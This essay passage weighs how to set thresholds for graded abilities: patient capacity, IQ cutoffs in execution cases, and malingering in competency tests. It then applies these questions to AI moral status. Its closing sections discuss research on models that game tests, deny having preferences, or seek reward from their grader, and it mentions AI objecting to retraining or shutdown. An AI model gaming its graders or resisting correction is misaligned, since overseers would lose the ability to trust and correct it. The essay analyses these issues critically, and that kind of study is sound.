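Abilities come in degrees. One patient understands the risks of an operation a little better than another, and one model builds slightly taller towers. Doctors still need a yes-or-no verdict because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision. They can explain the operation again to a patient who narrowly fails the assessment, and follow her wishes where possible, but if she and her family still disagree about the operation, one side has to prevail. Somebody therefore has to set a threshold, and the scores alone don't determine where it should be.

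### Two cut-offs for the same patients

Researchers studying consent in Alzheimer's disease used two methods to decide who was capable of consenting, and compared the results. They interviewed 37 people with mild to moderate disease, and 15 healthy people who cared for someone with it, about joining a hypothetical drug trial with fairly low risks. They used a research version of the MacCAT-T, which scores understanding out of 26, appreciation out of 6 and reasoning out of 8.

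One set of cut-offs came from the scores of healthy carers. A patient failed an ability by scoring more than two standard deviations below the carers' average. The other set came from the judgement of three psychiatrists, who listened to recordings of 18 of the patients, without seeing the scores, and decided whether each patient could consent to this trial. The researchers then found the scores that best separated the patients whom most of the psychiatrists judged capable from the rest. These cut-offs were 18 for understanding, 5 for appreciation and 6 for reasoning.

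Of the 37 patients, 31 (84%) failed on at least one ability when judged by the healthy norms, and 23 (62%) when judged by the expert cut-offs. Eight people would therefore keep or lose the right to decide depending on which method a hospital adopted, even if none of their answers changed.

The norms were strict because the carers found the interview easy. On appreciation, 13 of the 15 got full marks. If the other two had scored 5, the cut-off would have been about 5.2. A patient would then have needed a perfect score to pass, and those two healthy carers would have failed. All 15 carers met the expert cut-offs.

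Even the expert cut-offs were stricter than the experts' own judgments. Two of the ten patients whom the psychiatrists had found capable missed the cut-off for appreciation. If missing any one cut-off counted as incapacity, 10 or 11 of the 18 recorded patients would fail, compared with the eight whom the psychiatrists failed. An assessor who sets a sensible pass mark for each ability and then requires patients to meet all of them can end up with a stricter overall standard than intended.

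The psychiatrists are also an imperfect standard. All three judged 16 of the patients and agreed on only 12, and the researchers could not tell whether the psychiatrists' leniency reflected a bias in favour of research. But the expert method at least bases the cutoff on a judgement about the particular decision, while two standard deviations is a convention that would be the same for a flu jab and for brain surgery.

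Karlawish, Kim and colleagues published a similar study in 2008. According to *Assessment tool helps gauge consent abilities of Alzheimer's subjects*, at least two of three psychiatrists found 39 patients (53%) capable, and the scores, particularly for understanding, predicted these verdicts well. Karlawish still did not recommend a fixed cut-off, explaining in Relias Media's *Tool measures capacity of Alzheimer's patients to give consent for research* that the cut-off could change with the study's risks and how cautious the ethics board is. Different boards can assess the risks of the same study very differently, so two hospitals could set different cut-offs for the same trial.

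Most doctors never have to choose a cut-off because they don't measure the abilities. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) reports that only 4% of psychiatrists use tools such as the MacCAT-T. It also reports that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with milder impairment, as one might expect if the diagnosis influences where doctors draw the line.

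### Raising the threshold with the stakes

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1989 that the threshold for competence should rise with the danger of the choice. A patient who will die without a safe treatment has far more to lose by wrongly refusing it than by wrongly accepting it. They would therefore require more ability for the refusal than for the consent, so the same patient could be competent to accept the treatment but, at the same time, not competent to refuse it.

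Critics find this odd, because a person's abilities don't change with the consequences of using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, whether she is making breakfast or taking the entrance test for chef school. Culver and Gert add that part of the point of finding a patient competent is to let her make whatever decision she wants about the treatment. If the doctor will accept only a "yes", there seems to be little point in asking her.

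Buchanan and Brock can accept that the ability stays the same, because they think a threshold balances two aims, respecting patients' choices and protecting people whose impairments put them at risk. If only the first aim mattered, doctors would honour every choice a patient could express, and nobody would assess capacity. Because both matter, it is reasonable to set the threshold differently when one option is much more dangerous.

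The reply seems right as far as it goes. In principle, the approach also doesn't favor patients who agree with their doctors, since consenting to a dangerous experimental operation would require meeting the higher threshold. But doctors mostly recommend treatments they think are good for the patient, so in practice the higher threshold will usually apply to patients who refuse.

Many clinicians already work this way. In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, the philosophers Fogal and Schwan cite an experiment in which experienced assessors' verdicts shifted with the risks and benefits facing the patient. They also cite guidelines from American psychiatrists, psychologists and lawyers that endorse the practice.

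### The cost of each mistake

There is another way to let the stakes matter, which leaves the required level of ability alone and changes how sure the doctor has to be. Let p be the probability that the patient has capacity. Let G be the cost of wrongly granting her authority (she lacks capacity and harms herself) and D the cost of wrongly denying it (she has capacity and somebody overrules her). Accepting her choice has an expected cost of (1 − p) × G, and overruling her has an expected cost of p × D. Accepting it is better when

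p > G / (G + D)

If wrongly accepting a patient's choice is as bad as wrongly overruling it, the doctor should accept the choice whenever the patient is more likely than not to have capacity. If wrongly accepting it is four times as bad, the probability of capacity has to exceed 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so a doctor who is 70% sure she has capacity should overrule her. If the same patient consents instead, and wrongly accepting her choice would be only a quarter as bad as wrongly overruling it, the threshold falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the same doctor should accept her decision.

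This gives Buchanan and Brock's result without implying that the woman becomes less able when she says no. It also answers the omelette objection, because an examiner who has seen only three omelettes may reasonably want to see more before risking a restaurant on the cook. But it justifies different treatment only when the doctor is unsure what the patient can do. If he knew exactly, p would be 0 or 1 and the stakes would not affect the verdict.

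The rule also works only if someone has already decided how much ability counts as capacity. A doctor who demands more ability because a choice is risky, and then demands more certainty for the same reason, counts the risk twice.

We can apply the rule to figures from the study of 157 patients on medical wards. Of the 24 patients with poor scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, 16 had capacity, so p was 0.67 for a patient about whom the doctors knew only the poor score. If a wrongful grant does 4 units of harm and a wrongful denial does 1, accepting all 24 patients' choices would do 8 × 4 = 32 units of harm, and overruling them all would do 16. If both mistakes do 1 unit of harm, accepting would do 8 and overruling would still do 16. In either case it is usually best to assess the patients properly first, since another half-hour of questions does far less harm than either mistake.

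The calculation becomes dangerous if p comes from the patient's group, because it is then a status test again. In a review by Sessums and colleagues, which Fogal and Schwan cite, the share of people who lacked capacity was 2.8% among healthy older adults, 26% among medical inpatients, 44% among nursing home residents and 68% among patients with learning disabilities. With the line at 0.8, doctors would have to overrule every medical inpatient they had not yet assessed, because the chance that such a patient has capacity is 74%. Even with the line at 0.5, everyone with a learning disability would lose the right to decide.

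The presumption of capacity prevents this, because anyone who doubts the patient's capacity needs evidence about her rather than about people like her. The English standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, sets the threshold at a probability of 0.5. If the threshold should depend on how bad each mistake is, 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad. When the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the burden of proof means that the patient keeps her right to decide.

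### IQ scores and the death penalty

American courts have had to decide what to do when a person's test score is so close to a legal cutoff that measurement error could have put it on either side. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled in *Atkins v. Virginia* that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, but left the states to decide who qualifies. The medical definition requires low intelligence, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset in childhood. Florida required a prisoner to show an IQ of 70 or below before a court would hear any other evidence, which ruled out Freddie Lee Hall, whose score was 71.

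In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four. An IQ test has a standard error of measurement, which describes how much a person's score would vary because of factors such as health, lucky guesses and the examiner's manner. For a score of 71, the 95% confidence interval for the true score is 66 to 76. The majority held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about how he copes with daily life.

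The stated range corresponds to a standard error of about 2.5 points. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that Hall's true score was 70 or lower was about one in three. The chance is closer to one in four after allowing for more people having true scores just above 71 than just below it. By the cost rule, a one-in-four chance justifies protecting him if wrongly executing a disabled man is more than three times as bad as wrongly sparing one who is not disabled. Hall asked only for a court to consider the rest of his evidence.

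With the line moved to 75, a prisoner who scores 76 could still make the same complaint, but it would be much weaker, because the chance that his true score is 70 or lower is under 1%. For scores just above 70, the ruling requires the court to look further rather than rely on the score alone.

Capacity interviews need such a zone even more than IQ tests do. The standard error of an IQ score is about a sixth of the population's standard deviation. In the Alzheimer's study, different interviewers saw the same eight patients twice within two weeks, and the agreement between their scores implies a standard error of 0.4 to 0.6 of the standard deviation among patients. Eight patients give only a rough estimate, but a hospital that treated a score one point below a cut-off as final would rely on a far less precise number than Florida did.

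Several scores near a cutoff are harder to interpret than one, as the case of Joseph Smith in Alabama showed. Smith, who had been convicted of murder, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All five were above 70, but the margin of error for the lowest extended down to 69. A federal court called it a close case, considered how he functioned in daily life and found him intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should combine multiple scores, but in May 2026 it dismissed the case in a single sentence without answering the question. According to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, five justices voted for the dismissal, which leaves the ruling in Smith's favour in place.

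Justice Sotomayor explains in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) that all the parties agreed the Constitution does not prescribe one formula. Alabama had suggested several methods for handling multiple IQ scores, including the average, the median, the highest score, and the overlap between the ranges of error. For Smith, the average is 74.6, the median 74 and the highest 78, and the three ranges given in the opinion overlap only between 72 and 75. All of these methods would therefore have put his IQ above 70. Justice Alito complains in his dissent that the Court has left lower courts without "workable rules", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026).

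On the scores alone, Alabama had a good argument. If the errors on the five tests are independent, the average has a standard error of only about 1.1 points, so 74.6 is far above 70. A court that looked only at the lowest score would also favour prisoners who take more tests. With five tests and a standard error of 2.5 points on each, the lowest score will on average be about 3 points below the true score. Using the highest score would be just as bad, because it will on average be about 3 points too high. But errors are not always independent. The majority in *Hall* had already warned that a flawed test, or one that examiners consistently give in a flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar wrong scores. The definition also depends on everyday functioning, so even a perfect average would give a court only part of the answer.

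Alabama also places the burden of proof differently from the law of capacity. To be protected, Smith had to prove on the balance of probabilities that he was disabled, whereas a patient doesn't have to prove anything to keep her right to decide. Both rules set the threshold at 50%, but if the evidence is evenly balanced, the patient keeps that right and the prisoner gets no protection.

### Fogal and Schwan's case against the single verdict

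Fogal and Schwan think that medicine should stop giving verdicts on capacity. They ask the reader to imagine two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, who both have moderate paranoia and mania and have both had sepsis from an infected toe. Both refuse to have the toe amputated, partly because their paranoia makes them doubt that they need it. Their choices are equally complex and their abilities are identical. But Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another episode of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat another episode in Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should accept Gretel's refusal and overrule Hansel's, and they expect most readers to agree.

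A doctor who adjusts the threshold to the risk will get this result by finding that Gretel has capacity and Hansel lacks it. Fogal and Schwan object to this on several grounds:

- Capacity is supposed to show whether a decision is autonomous, meaning that the person governs it by their own beliefs and values. Hansel's decision is exactly as autonomous as Gretel's, so the verdict must be tracking something else.
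- The doctors are overruling an autonomous choice for Hansel's own good, which is paternalism. A finding of incapacity hides this by suggesting that he had no real choice to respect.
- The verdict can't justify taking the decision away from him, because the doctors have to weigh his autonomy against his welfare before they can reach it. It is the conclusion of the argument, presented as a premise.

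Ignoring risk would not help, because any fixed threshold would then treat both patients alike. If the threshold is low enough to let Gretel refuse, Hansel dies. If it is high enough to protect Hansel, Gretel loses a toe against her will for a modest benefit.

They would replace the verdict with a score on a properly tested, continuous scale that measures only autonomy. Doctors would then openly weigh that score against the patient's welfare and values, the harm of forcing treatment, and fairness. In Hansel's case, the doctors would record that his refusal was partly autonomous but that saving his life mattered more.

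One objection is that patients would lose a safeguard. Fogal and Schwan reply that the safeguard lies in examining a patient's abilities and the risks, and that doctors can record their reasons without using the word "capacity". This reply underestimates how much the verdict itself protects patients. Once a doctor finds that a patient has capacity, his opinion of her choice no longer counts. If he could instead weigh her autonomy against her welfare, he could overrule a patient with unusual values because of his own view of what is good for her, as he could under the outcome test. Doctors already disagree about patients' abilities, and they would also have to agree on how much weight to give autonomy and welfare.

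Fogal and Schwan partly anticipate this. They allow for a score that most adults could reach, above which the patient's choice would prevail whatever the risks. That would protect most patients, but it is a threshold on a graded ability, much like the one they want to abolish. Somebody must still decide whether patients who score below it can make their own choice. The measure does not exist yet, and they leave the legal questions aside.

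Their point about concealment is still good. A hospital could act on it and keep the verdict by requiring assessors to write down what the patient can do, how risky the choice is, and how the risk affected the conclusion. Hansel's family could then challenge the judgement about risk without having to prove that he reasons better than the doctors say. Separating ability from the verdict would be useful for AI too, because an engineer can report how goal-directed a system is without deciding how anyone should treat it.

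### A threshold with no one who must pass

The threshold for patients cannot rise very far, no matter how dangerous the decision is, because most ordinary adults must pass. This requirement comes from a political commitment to let adults make most choices for themselves, including harmful ones, not from evidence that most adults decide well. It would be intolerable for hospitals to apply a much stricter standard than the rest of society. So if half of a healthy comparison group fails a capacity test, researchers know the test is too hard, even without a theory of autonomy.

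No group of AI systems must pass in this way. A threshold for them would need some other anchor, and there are several candidates.

The level that ordinary adults reach matters in medicine because a test that failed them would be unacceptable, not because anything special happens at that score. Matching that level is therefore a poor threshold for AI agency, though it is the most obvious one. A chatbot that answered questions about an invented patient perfectly would easily exceed it without having any decision of its own to make.

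Norms taken from AI systems would be even less stable. Under a rule that passed any system scoring no more than two standard deviations below the average, an unchanged system could pass one year and fail the next, because the average would rise with each generation of models. Developers could also move the cutoff by releasing many weak models or many strong ones.

Expert judgement worked tolerably well for the Alzheimer's patients because psychiatrists regularly assess such people and know many whose capacity nobody doubts. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems whose status as agents is settled. A panel could still set a cut-off, but it would mostly reflect what the panel already believed.

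The best available way to set the threshold seems to be to compare how bad the two mistakes would be. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, cites an argument by Sebo and Long that a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that a system is conscious is enough to warrant moral consideration when the potential harm is severe. By this comparison, that threshold is correct if wrongly denying consideration is 999 times as bad as wrongly granting it. That ratio could be reasonable for a precaution that takes little effort, such as keeping records of how developers designed a system. It would be much harder to defend for a right to refuse being switched off, since granting that right by mistake could put people in danger.

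So each protection or power for AI would have its own threshold. However, applying the rule requires a probability, and no behavioural test can yet distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Repeating a test thousands of times would reduce the random error in its score, but would not show what a given score implies about consciousness or agency.

When the probability is this uncertain, the verdict depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Adults are presumed to have capacity because most of them do and because overruling a capable person is a serious wrong. Neither reason carries over to AI systems, because their capacities are what is in question. Anyone who wants a system to have a say over its own treatment therefore has to supply the evidence that it has capacity. It would be reasonable to require less evidence for precautions that are easy to take, and strong evidence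 for powers that would be harmful to grant by mistake.

### Tiers of protection

Mikeda proposes tiers instead of a single cutoff. Evaluators would rate the evidence about an AI system on five dimensions, each with three thresholds, and the developer would take on new obligations as the system reached each threshold. The table gives examples.

| Dimension | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
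| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | Document design decisions | Hold an ethical review | Presume that the system is conscious |
| Good and bad feelings | Don't trigger aversive signals gratuitously | Monitor welfare | Harm its welfare only with strong justification |
| Awareness of its own thinking | Be open about its abilities and limits | Tell it about significant changes | Seek something like consent before altering how it thinks |
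| A continuing sense of self | Consider continuity when updating it | Avoid arbitrary resets | Strongly protect it from deletion |
| Agency | Document its goals | Let it pursue its goals where this is safe | Don't interfere with it |

Tiers are attractive because a small measurement error has a small effect. A developer who misjudges a system by one tier may write too few reports or hold a needless review, whereas with a single cutoff the same mistake could give a system everything or nothing. But with more cutoffs, more systems will be close to one, so mistakes will be milder but more frequent.

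Mikeda offers two ways to combine the dimensions into an overall stage from 0 to 4. Under the nested method, a system needs evidence of consciousness to reach Stage 1, awareness of its own processing as well to reach Stage 2, and also a continuing self and agency to reach Stage 3. The other method counts thresholds, and a system reaches Stage 4 if any one dimension meets its highest threshold. A relentlessly goal-directed system with no sign of consciousness could therefore reach Stage 4 by counting but stay at Stage 0 under the nested method. Mikeda suggests the nested method when evaluators can inspect how a system works and the counting method when they can't, so the verdict could depend on whether the developer allows inspection.

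Mikeda's examples show how hard the tiers are to apply. Replika, a companion app, remembers its users and produces reflective diary entries, but Mikeda thinks these features were engineered to seem lifelike and puts it at Stage 1 on the counting method. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's computer, carries out tasks by itself and writes new skills. Mikeda says it meets the lowest threshold for awareness of its own thinking and for a continuing self, and is approaching the middle threshold for agency. OpenClaw therefore appears to pass the lowest threshold on three dimensions, which would put it at Stage 2 under the counting method, but Mikeda puts it at Stage 1. The levels of evidence have names such as "weak" and "moderate" but no measurable definitions, so two careful evaluators could easily disagree by a stage.

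Mikeda calls the placement of the thresholds provisional and wants expert panels and public deliberation to test it. In the meantime, the most practical suggestion is to monitor systems close to a threshold. A developer might add lasting memory in one update, emotional adaptation in the next and more independent goals in a third, without any single change seeming large enough to require a review.

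Tiers suit obligations that developers can fulfil to varying degrees, such as monitoring and keeping records. They are less helpful at the highest thresholds for agency and self-awareness, where the system would gain some say over what happens to it. If the system objects to retraining, the developer either retrains it or does not, so evaluators still face a yes-or-no question about who decides.

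## How tests are gamed when a legal status is at stake

When a threshold decides who keeps a right, somebody usually gains if the result falls on one side. Gaming a test means changing its result without changing the property it should detect. It doesn't have to involve lying. A student games an exam by memorising its answers, but not by learning the material because there is an exam. The person or AI system being tested can game the test, and so can the assessor or the AI system's developer.

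| Who | Makes ability look greater | Makes ability look smaller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | A defendant recites what a judge does without understanding it | A defendant pretends not to know what a judge does |
| Assessor | A court accepts recited answers so that a trial can go ahead | A doctor doubts a patient's capacity because she refuses treatment |
| Developer | A company trains its system on the tasks in the test | A company trains its system to deny having preferences |

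Most hospital patients want to keep the right to decide and have little reason to fake incapacity. The evidence on faking comes mainly from criminal cases and compensation claims, where a person can benefit from doing badly on a test.

### Defendants who pretend to be unfit for trial

American courts may not try a defendant who is incompetent. To be competent under the Supreme Court's standard in *Dusky v. United States*, a defendant must be able to consult a lawyer "with a reasonable degree of rational understanding" and must understand the proceedings. Like the separate test for medical decisions, this one concerns what the person can do. *Competency Restoration for Adult Defendants in Different Treatment Environments* (2019) puts the number of requests for competency evaluations at 50,000 to 60,000 a year.

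A finding of incompetence suspends the trial, so some defendants fake incompetence. Rubenzer, in *Faking in Competency to Stand Trial Evaluations*, cites a national survey in which examiners estimated that 24% of defendants were feigning and another 10% were presenting themselves invalidly in some other way. The true rate could be higher or lower, because examiners can't count the defendants who fooled them and may suspect some who are really ill.

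Examiners' suspicions also don't closely follow the test scores. *Gender and Malingering in Defendants Deemed Incompetent to Stand Trial* (2021) covers 1,748 patients whom courts had committed as incompetent. Evaluators believed that over 23% of the men but under 15% of the women were malingering, meaning faking or grossly exaggerating symptoms to gain something. Yet the men scored only slightly higher on a structured assessment of feigned symptoms. The researchers think differences in symptoms and arrest records may explain the gap. An evaluator who trusts a man less because of his arrest record is judging him partly by a category, as in a status test.

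Some defendants invent symptoms, such as hearing voices, and others pretend not to know what a jury does. Palo Alto University's *Multiple Feigning Strategies Used in Competence (CST) Evaluations* describes a study of both strategies among 203 patients at two state hospitals. An examiner who checks only for invented symptoms could miss a defendant who fakes only ignorance.

To detect feigned memory loss, examiners use effort tests, which look difficult but are easy enough for most people with real memory problems to pass. Among 166 defendants in a study by Paradis, Solomon and colleagues (2013), 25 claimed to have memory problems. Of those 25, almost half failed both of the effort tests used, and 64% failed at least one. Whether examiners require one failure or two greatly affects an honest defendant's risk of being judged to be feigning. If he has a 10% chance of failing each test, and the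 failures are independent, he has a 1% chance of failing both but a 19% chance of failing at least one.

The most convincing evidence that someone is failing a test on purpose is a score below chance. Suppose an examiner shows somebody 50 pictures, then presents 50 pairs and asks which picture in each pair they saw before. A person who remembers nothing will guess about 25 correctly, and will get 15 or fewer only about three times in a thousand. Someone who scores 12 has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and deliberately given the wrong answer.

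Less extreme failures are harder to interpret. *A unifying theory for cognitive abnormalities in functional neurological disorders* reviews research on patients whose symptoms, such as seizures or weakness, come from a problem in how the brain works rather than from visible damage. The share who passed effort tests ranged from 48.8% in one study to 100% in another, and patients rarely scored below chance. These patients had volunteered for research, where they had little to gain by faking, so failing an effort test does not prove fraud.

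A defendant who deliberately gives wrong answers to avoid a trial apparently knows that he faces one, that the examiner's opinion matters and which answers would help him. This shows some ability, but it doesn't show that he is competent, because people can exaggerate a real illness. Eight of the suspected malingerers in the study by Paradis and colleagues had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

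### Claimants who stop lifting early

In a physical functional capacity evaluation, a worker who stops lifting early may appear more disabled than he is, so the evaluator watches for signs of maximal effort. If the worker stops before enough of these signs appear, the evaluator records "submaximal effort", which some readers of the report take to mean that he was unmotivated.

Trippolini, Dijkstra and colleagues tested how consistently evaluators judge whether a patient is making a full effort in *Reliability of Clinician Rated Physical Effort Determination During Functional Capacity Evaluation* (2013). They showed 21 physiotherapists 18 silent videos of four patients with chronic pain, twice, ten months apart. The physiotherapists agreed substantially with each other on whether effort was submaximal, with a kappa of 0.68 the first time and 0.77 the second. But the second time, they reversed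 23 of their 108 original findings of submaximal effort, so a worker judged to be holding back would have had about a one in five chance of being cleared by the same person on another day. Almost half the physiotherapists described two of the videos as debatable because of how the patient behaved when in pain.

Agreement between evaluators doesn't show how often they were right. In *Which instruments can detect submaximal physical and functional capacity*, van der Meer, Trippolini and colleagues reviewed seven studies of people with chronic back pain and identified three good studies with a specificity of between 75% and 100%. Specificity is the share of people making a full effort whom the check correctly clears. *A Laboratory Word Memory Test Analogue Differentiates Intentional Feigning from True Responding* cites estimates that 30 to 40% of people feign cognitive impairment in medico-legal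 and neuropsychological evaluations. Suppose the lower figure also applies to lifting tests, so that 30 of 100 claimants hold back. With a specificity of 75%, the check would wrongly flag 17 or 18 of the 70 honest claimants. Even if it caught all 30 who held back, more than a third of the people it flagged would be honest.

Schwab, Van de Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Functional capacity evaluations in medico-legal contexts*, reviewed 51 articles and concluded that evaluators struggle to tell low effort from a person's real limits. In one of the studies they cite, people's confidence in their abilities was associated with how much they lifted. A frightened worker may therefore stop lifting at the same point as a dishonest one. Schwab and colleagues advise against simple pass-or-fail effort tests and recommend combining validated tests with observation and physiological measures. Their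 advice seems sensible, although 21 of the 51 articles were opinion or discussion papers.

### Teaching defendants what the examiner will ask

When a court finds a defendant incompetent, the state usually tries to make him competent so that the trial can continue. For people with psychosis, this generally involves medication. Defendants with intellectual disabilities may never have been competent, so some hospitals teach them about trials and then assess them again.

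Rhode Island's programme, the Slater Method, consists of five modules of one-to-one training:

- The charges, the possible pleas and their consequences
- The people in a courtroom
- Trials and plea bargaining
- Talking to a lawyer and giving evidence
- Coping with the stress of the proceedings

*A Training Program for Defendants With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wall and Christopher, 2012) compared 18 people who received the training with 12 who received only standard care. Training sessions take place at least weekly for up to two years. Psychiatrists judged that 11 of the 18 (61.1%) had become competent, compared with two of the 12 (16.7%). Participants were not randomly assigned. The training went to people who were already receiving state disability services, and they were about ten years younger on average than the others. The difference remained after adjusting for age, but 30 people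 are too few to rule out other explanations.

In *Training for Competence* (Schouten, 2003), the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten had already objected to an earlier account of the programme, worrying that such training makes people appear competent without making them competent. A patient with dementia may learn to give the date and the name of the hospital because nurses and doctors keep asking, but this doesn't show that she can make a decision. A person may learn to take a particular bus without being able to plan a new journey or cope with a changed timetable. A defendant may learn to say, without knowing what it means, that the opposing lawyer might try to trip him up.

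The legal standard makes rote learning easier. Schouten quotes a court's minimal criteria, which include knowing that there is a judge, that a prosecutor will seek a conviction and that a lawyer will defend against the charge. A defendant could memorise these facts. But real trials are long and hostile, and the defendant may have to decide whether to give evidence or waive the right to a jury.

Wall and Christopher reply that people with mental illnesses also return to court without being perfectly well, and nobody thinks their competence is an illusion. Some defendants never become competent despite the training, so the training doesn't just teach everyone to pass. Wall and Christopher think the defendants who succeed can learn and use new information, only more slowly. They want examiners to tell the court which abilities a defendant still lacks.

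Teaching is not gaming if the defendant ends up understanding the trial, and the Mental Capacity Act requires the same kind of help for patients. But the comparison of 11 with two doesn't show whether these defendants understood, because the result was a psychiatrist's opinion and Schouten complains that trained answers can mislead psychiatrists. A better check would ask about situations the training never covered, such as what the defendant would do if a witness lied or if the lawyer recommended a plea the defendant disliked.

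Unusually, the state benefits when the defendant passes. A patient who regains capacity with a doctor's help gains control over her treatment, whereas a defendant who passes this test can be put on trial. The consequences were mild for this group. All but one of those who became competent through the training entered pleas and served no prison time, and the other served four months.

### Reasons made up for the doctor

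A patient may also give the answer an assessor needs without meaning to deceive anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Tony Hope and colleagues that a patient with anorexia may feel strongly that she is fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin. In the same way, a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The feeling may determine what she does, but it is not a belief she can defend. When the doctor asks why she refuses treatment, the only logical answer she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight.

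Hope and colleagues think the patient may not have clearly held this preference before the conversation, but constructed it to make a rational argument "that can satisfy her physician". The assessor then gives her full marks for reasoning because her refusal follows from her preference, even though the preference didn't cause the refusal. Hope and colleagues also found that patients used different words for the same experience at different times, which makes it harder to tell a false belief from an unusual value.

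Preferences that people form during a conversation aren't necessarily fake. Many patients have never thought about amputation until a surgeon suggests it, and explaining a choice can help them discover what they want. An assessor could ask again a few days later and look for signs that the preference affects other decisions. A patient who says she would rather die than gain weight but is also making plans for university may not have described her priorities accurately.

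### Doctors who doubt only the patients who refuse

Clinicians now generally accept that refusing their advice is not proof of incapacity. But a doctor who disapproves of a refusal can still use a functional test to find the patient incapable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people tend to think emotion has distorted a decision when they dislike it, and rarely otherwise. A doctor may therefore see fear as a sign of poor reasoning in a patient who refuses surgery, but as a natural reaction in one who agrees to it.

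The choice of whom to test can also bias the outcome, even if every assessment is fair. Suppose 100 patients accept a treatment and 100 refuse it, and 20 in each group lack capacity. The assessment is right 90% of the time, but doctors use it only on those who refuse. They will correctly judge 18 of these patients incapable and misjudge eight who are capable. All 26 people who lose the right to decide will have disagreed with their doctors, while 20 incapable patients who agreed will go unnoticed.

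Hospitals could reduce this bias by listing signs that justify an assessment, such as new confusion, and applying the list whatever the patient decides. They could also check the notes of a random sample of patients who consented. Assessing everyone would be even fairer, but it would conflict with the presumption of capacity and intrude on many people who have no difficulty deciding.

### Markers that a model copies from human text

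An AI system can game a test without anybody intending it. Philosophers including Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem, which Mikeda summarises. Researchers who look for consciousness in other species use behavioural markers, such as tending a wound. But a system trained on human writing has learned from many descriptions of people showing such markers, and may reproduce them without the consciousness that underlies them in people.

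Training on human text can greatly weaken a marker as evidence of consciousness. Suppose 90% of conscious beings show a certain marker and only 5% of non-conscious things do. Observing the marker then multiplies the odds of consciousness by 18, so an initial probability of 1% rises to about 15%. If training leads 85% of non-conscious systems to show the marker too, observing it multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the probability stays at about 1%. The system behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second, training is also a good explanation for the behaviour.

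Mikeda considers the risk very high for Replika, the companion app, because its developers trained it further on emotional conversations. We would therefore expect it to express empathy whether or not it feels anything. A capacity interview would have the same weakness, because the human writing used to train language models includes many examples of patients explaining medical decisions.

Tests of goal-directedness are less vulnerable to gaming if they measure only behaviour. On Dennett's view, a system that imitates the pursuit of a goal in every situation, overcoming obstacles and adapting to changes, is pursuing that goal. The imitation might still fail in situations that the tester didn't try. Gaming is most serious when someone treats the behaviour as evidence of something further, such as a wish that deserves respect.

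### Models that deny having preferences

Training can also remove the markers. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each one, the model was asked which creative writing task it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. It then did the task and answered a survey about what its thinking had been like. An AI judge labelled the answers, and people checked a sample.

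Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the first answers, and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the survey answers. These averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Denial in the first answer | Denial in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 family | 82–95% | 82–95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Llama family, Mistral Large, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Near zero | Near zero |

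DeTure concludes that developers train models to deny having experiences, because denial rates are similar among models from the same company. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the experiment covered only what the models wrote and not how developers trained them. Differences between companies in training data and in how closely their models follow instructions could also explain the pattern. The survey's introduction cited research on AI introspection and presented honest self-report as the aim, which may have encouraged some models to describe experiences. The labels also count "this is genuinely uncertain" the same as a flat denial.

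DeTure also argues that the denial is shallow, because models that deny having preferences choose writing tasks about thresholds, archives and silence. An AI reader interpreted these tasks as disguised descriptions of a self. This evidence is weak because all 100 tasks were chosen by models that had denied preferences, with no comparison sample from the other models, and such themes are common in creative writing. When DeTure counted tasks explicitly about consciousness, the models that denied preferences chose them less often than the others did (30.8% against 53.2%).

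DeTure regards trained denial as dishonesty that could spread to a model's other reports about itself. But nobody knows whether the denials are false. Choosing a writing task on request is poor evidence of a preference, because a program that picks at random would also choose one. Models that readily describe their experiences may be just as unreliable if they learned to do so from human writing.

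The differences between companies still matter for any legal test. If a system's status depended on what it says about itself, its developer could largely determine the result through training, and the rates in this study ranged from near zero to almost 100%. A doctor who asks a patient what she wants doesn't have to worry that the hospital has trained her to give a particular answer.

### Models that please their grader

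Developers often train models with a grader, an automated process that scores each answer. A model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way, so a good score can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

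In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. To the extent that a copy's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preferences rather than the leadership's, the model is seeking reward.

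Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

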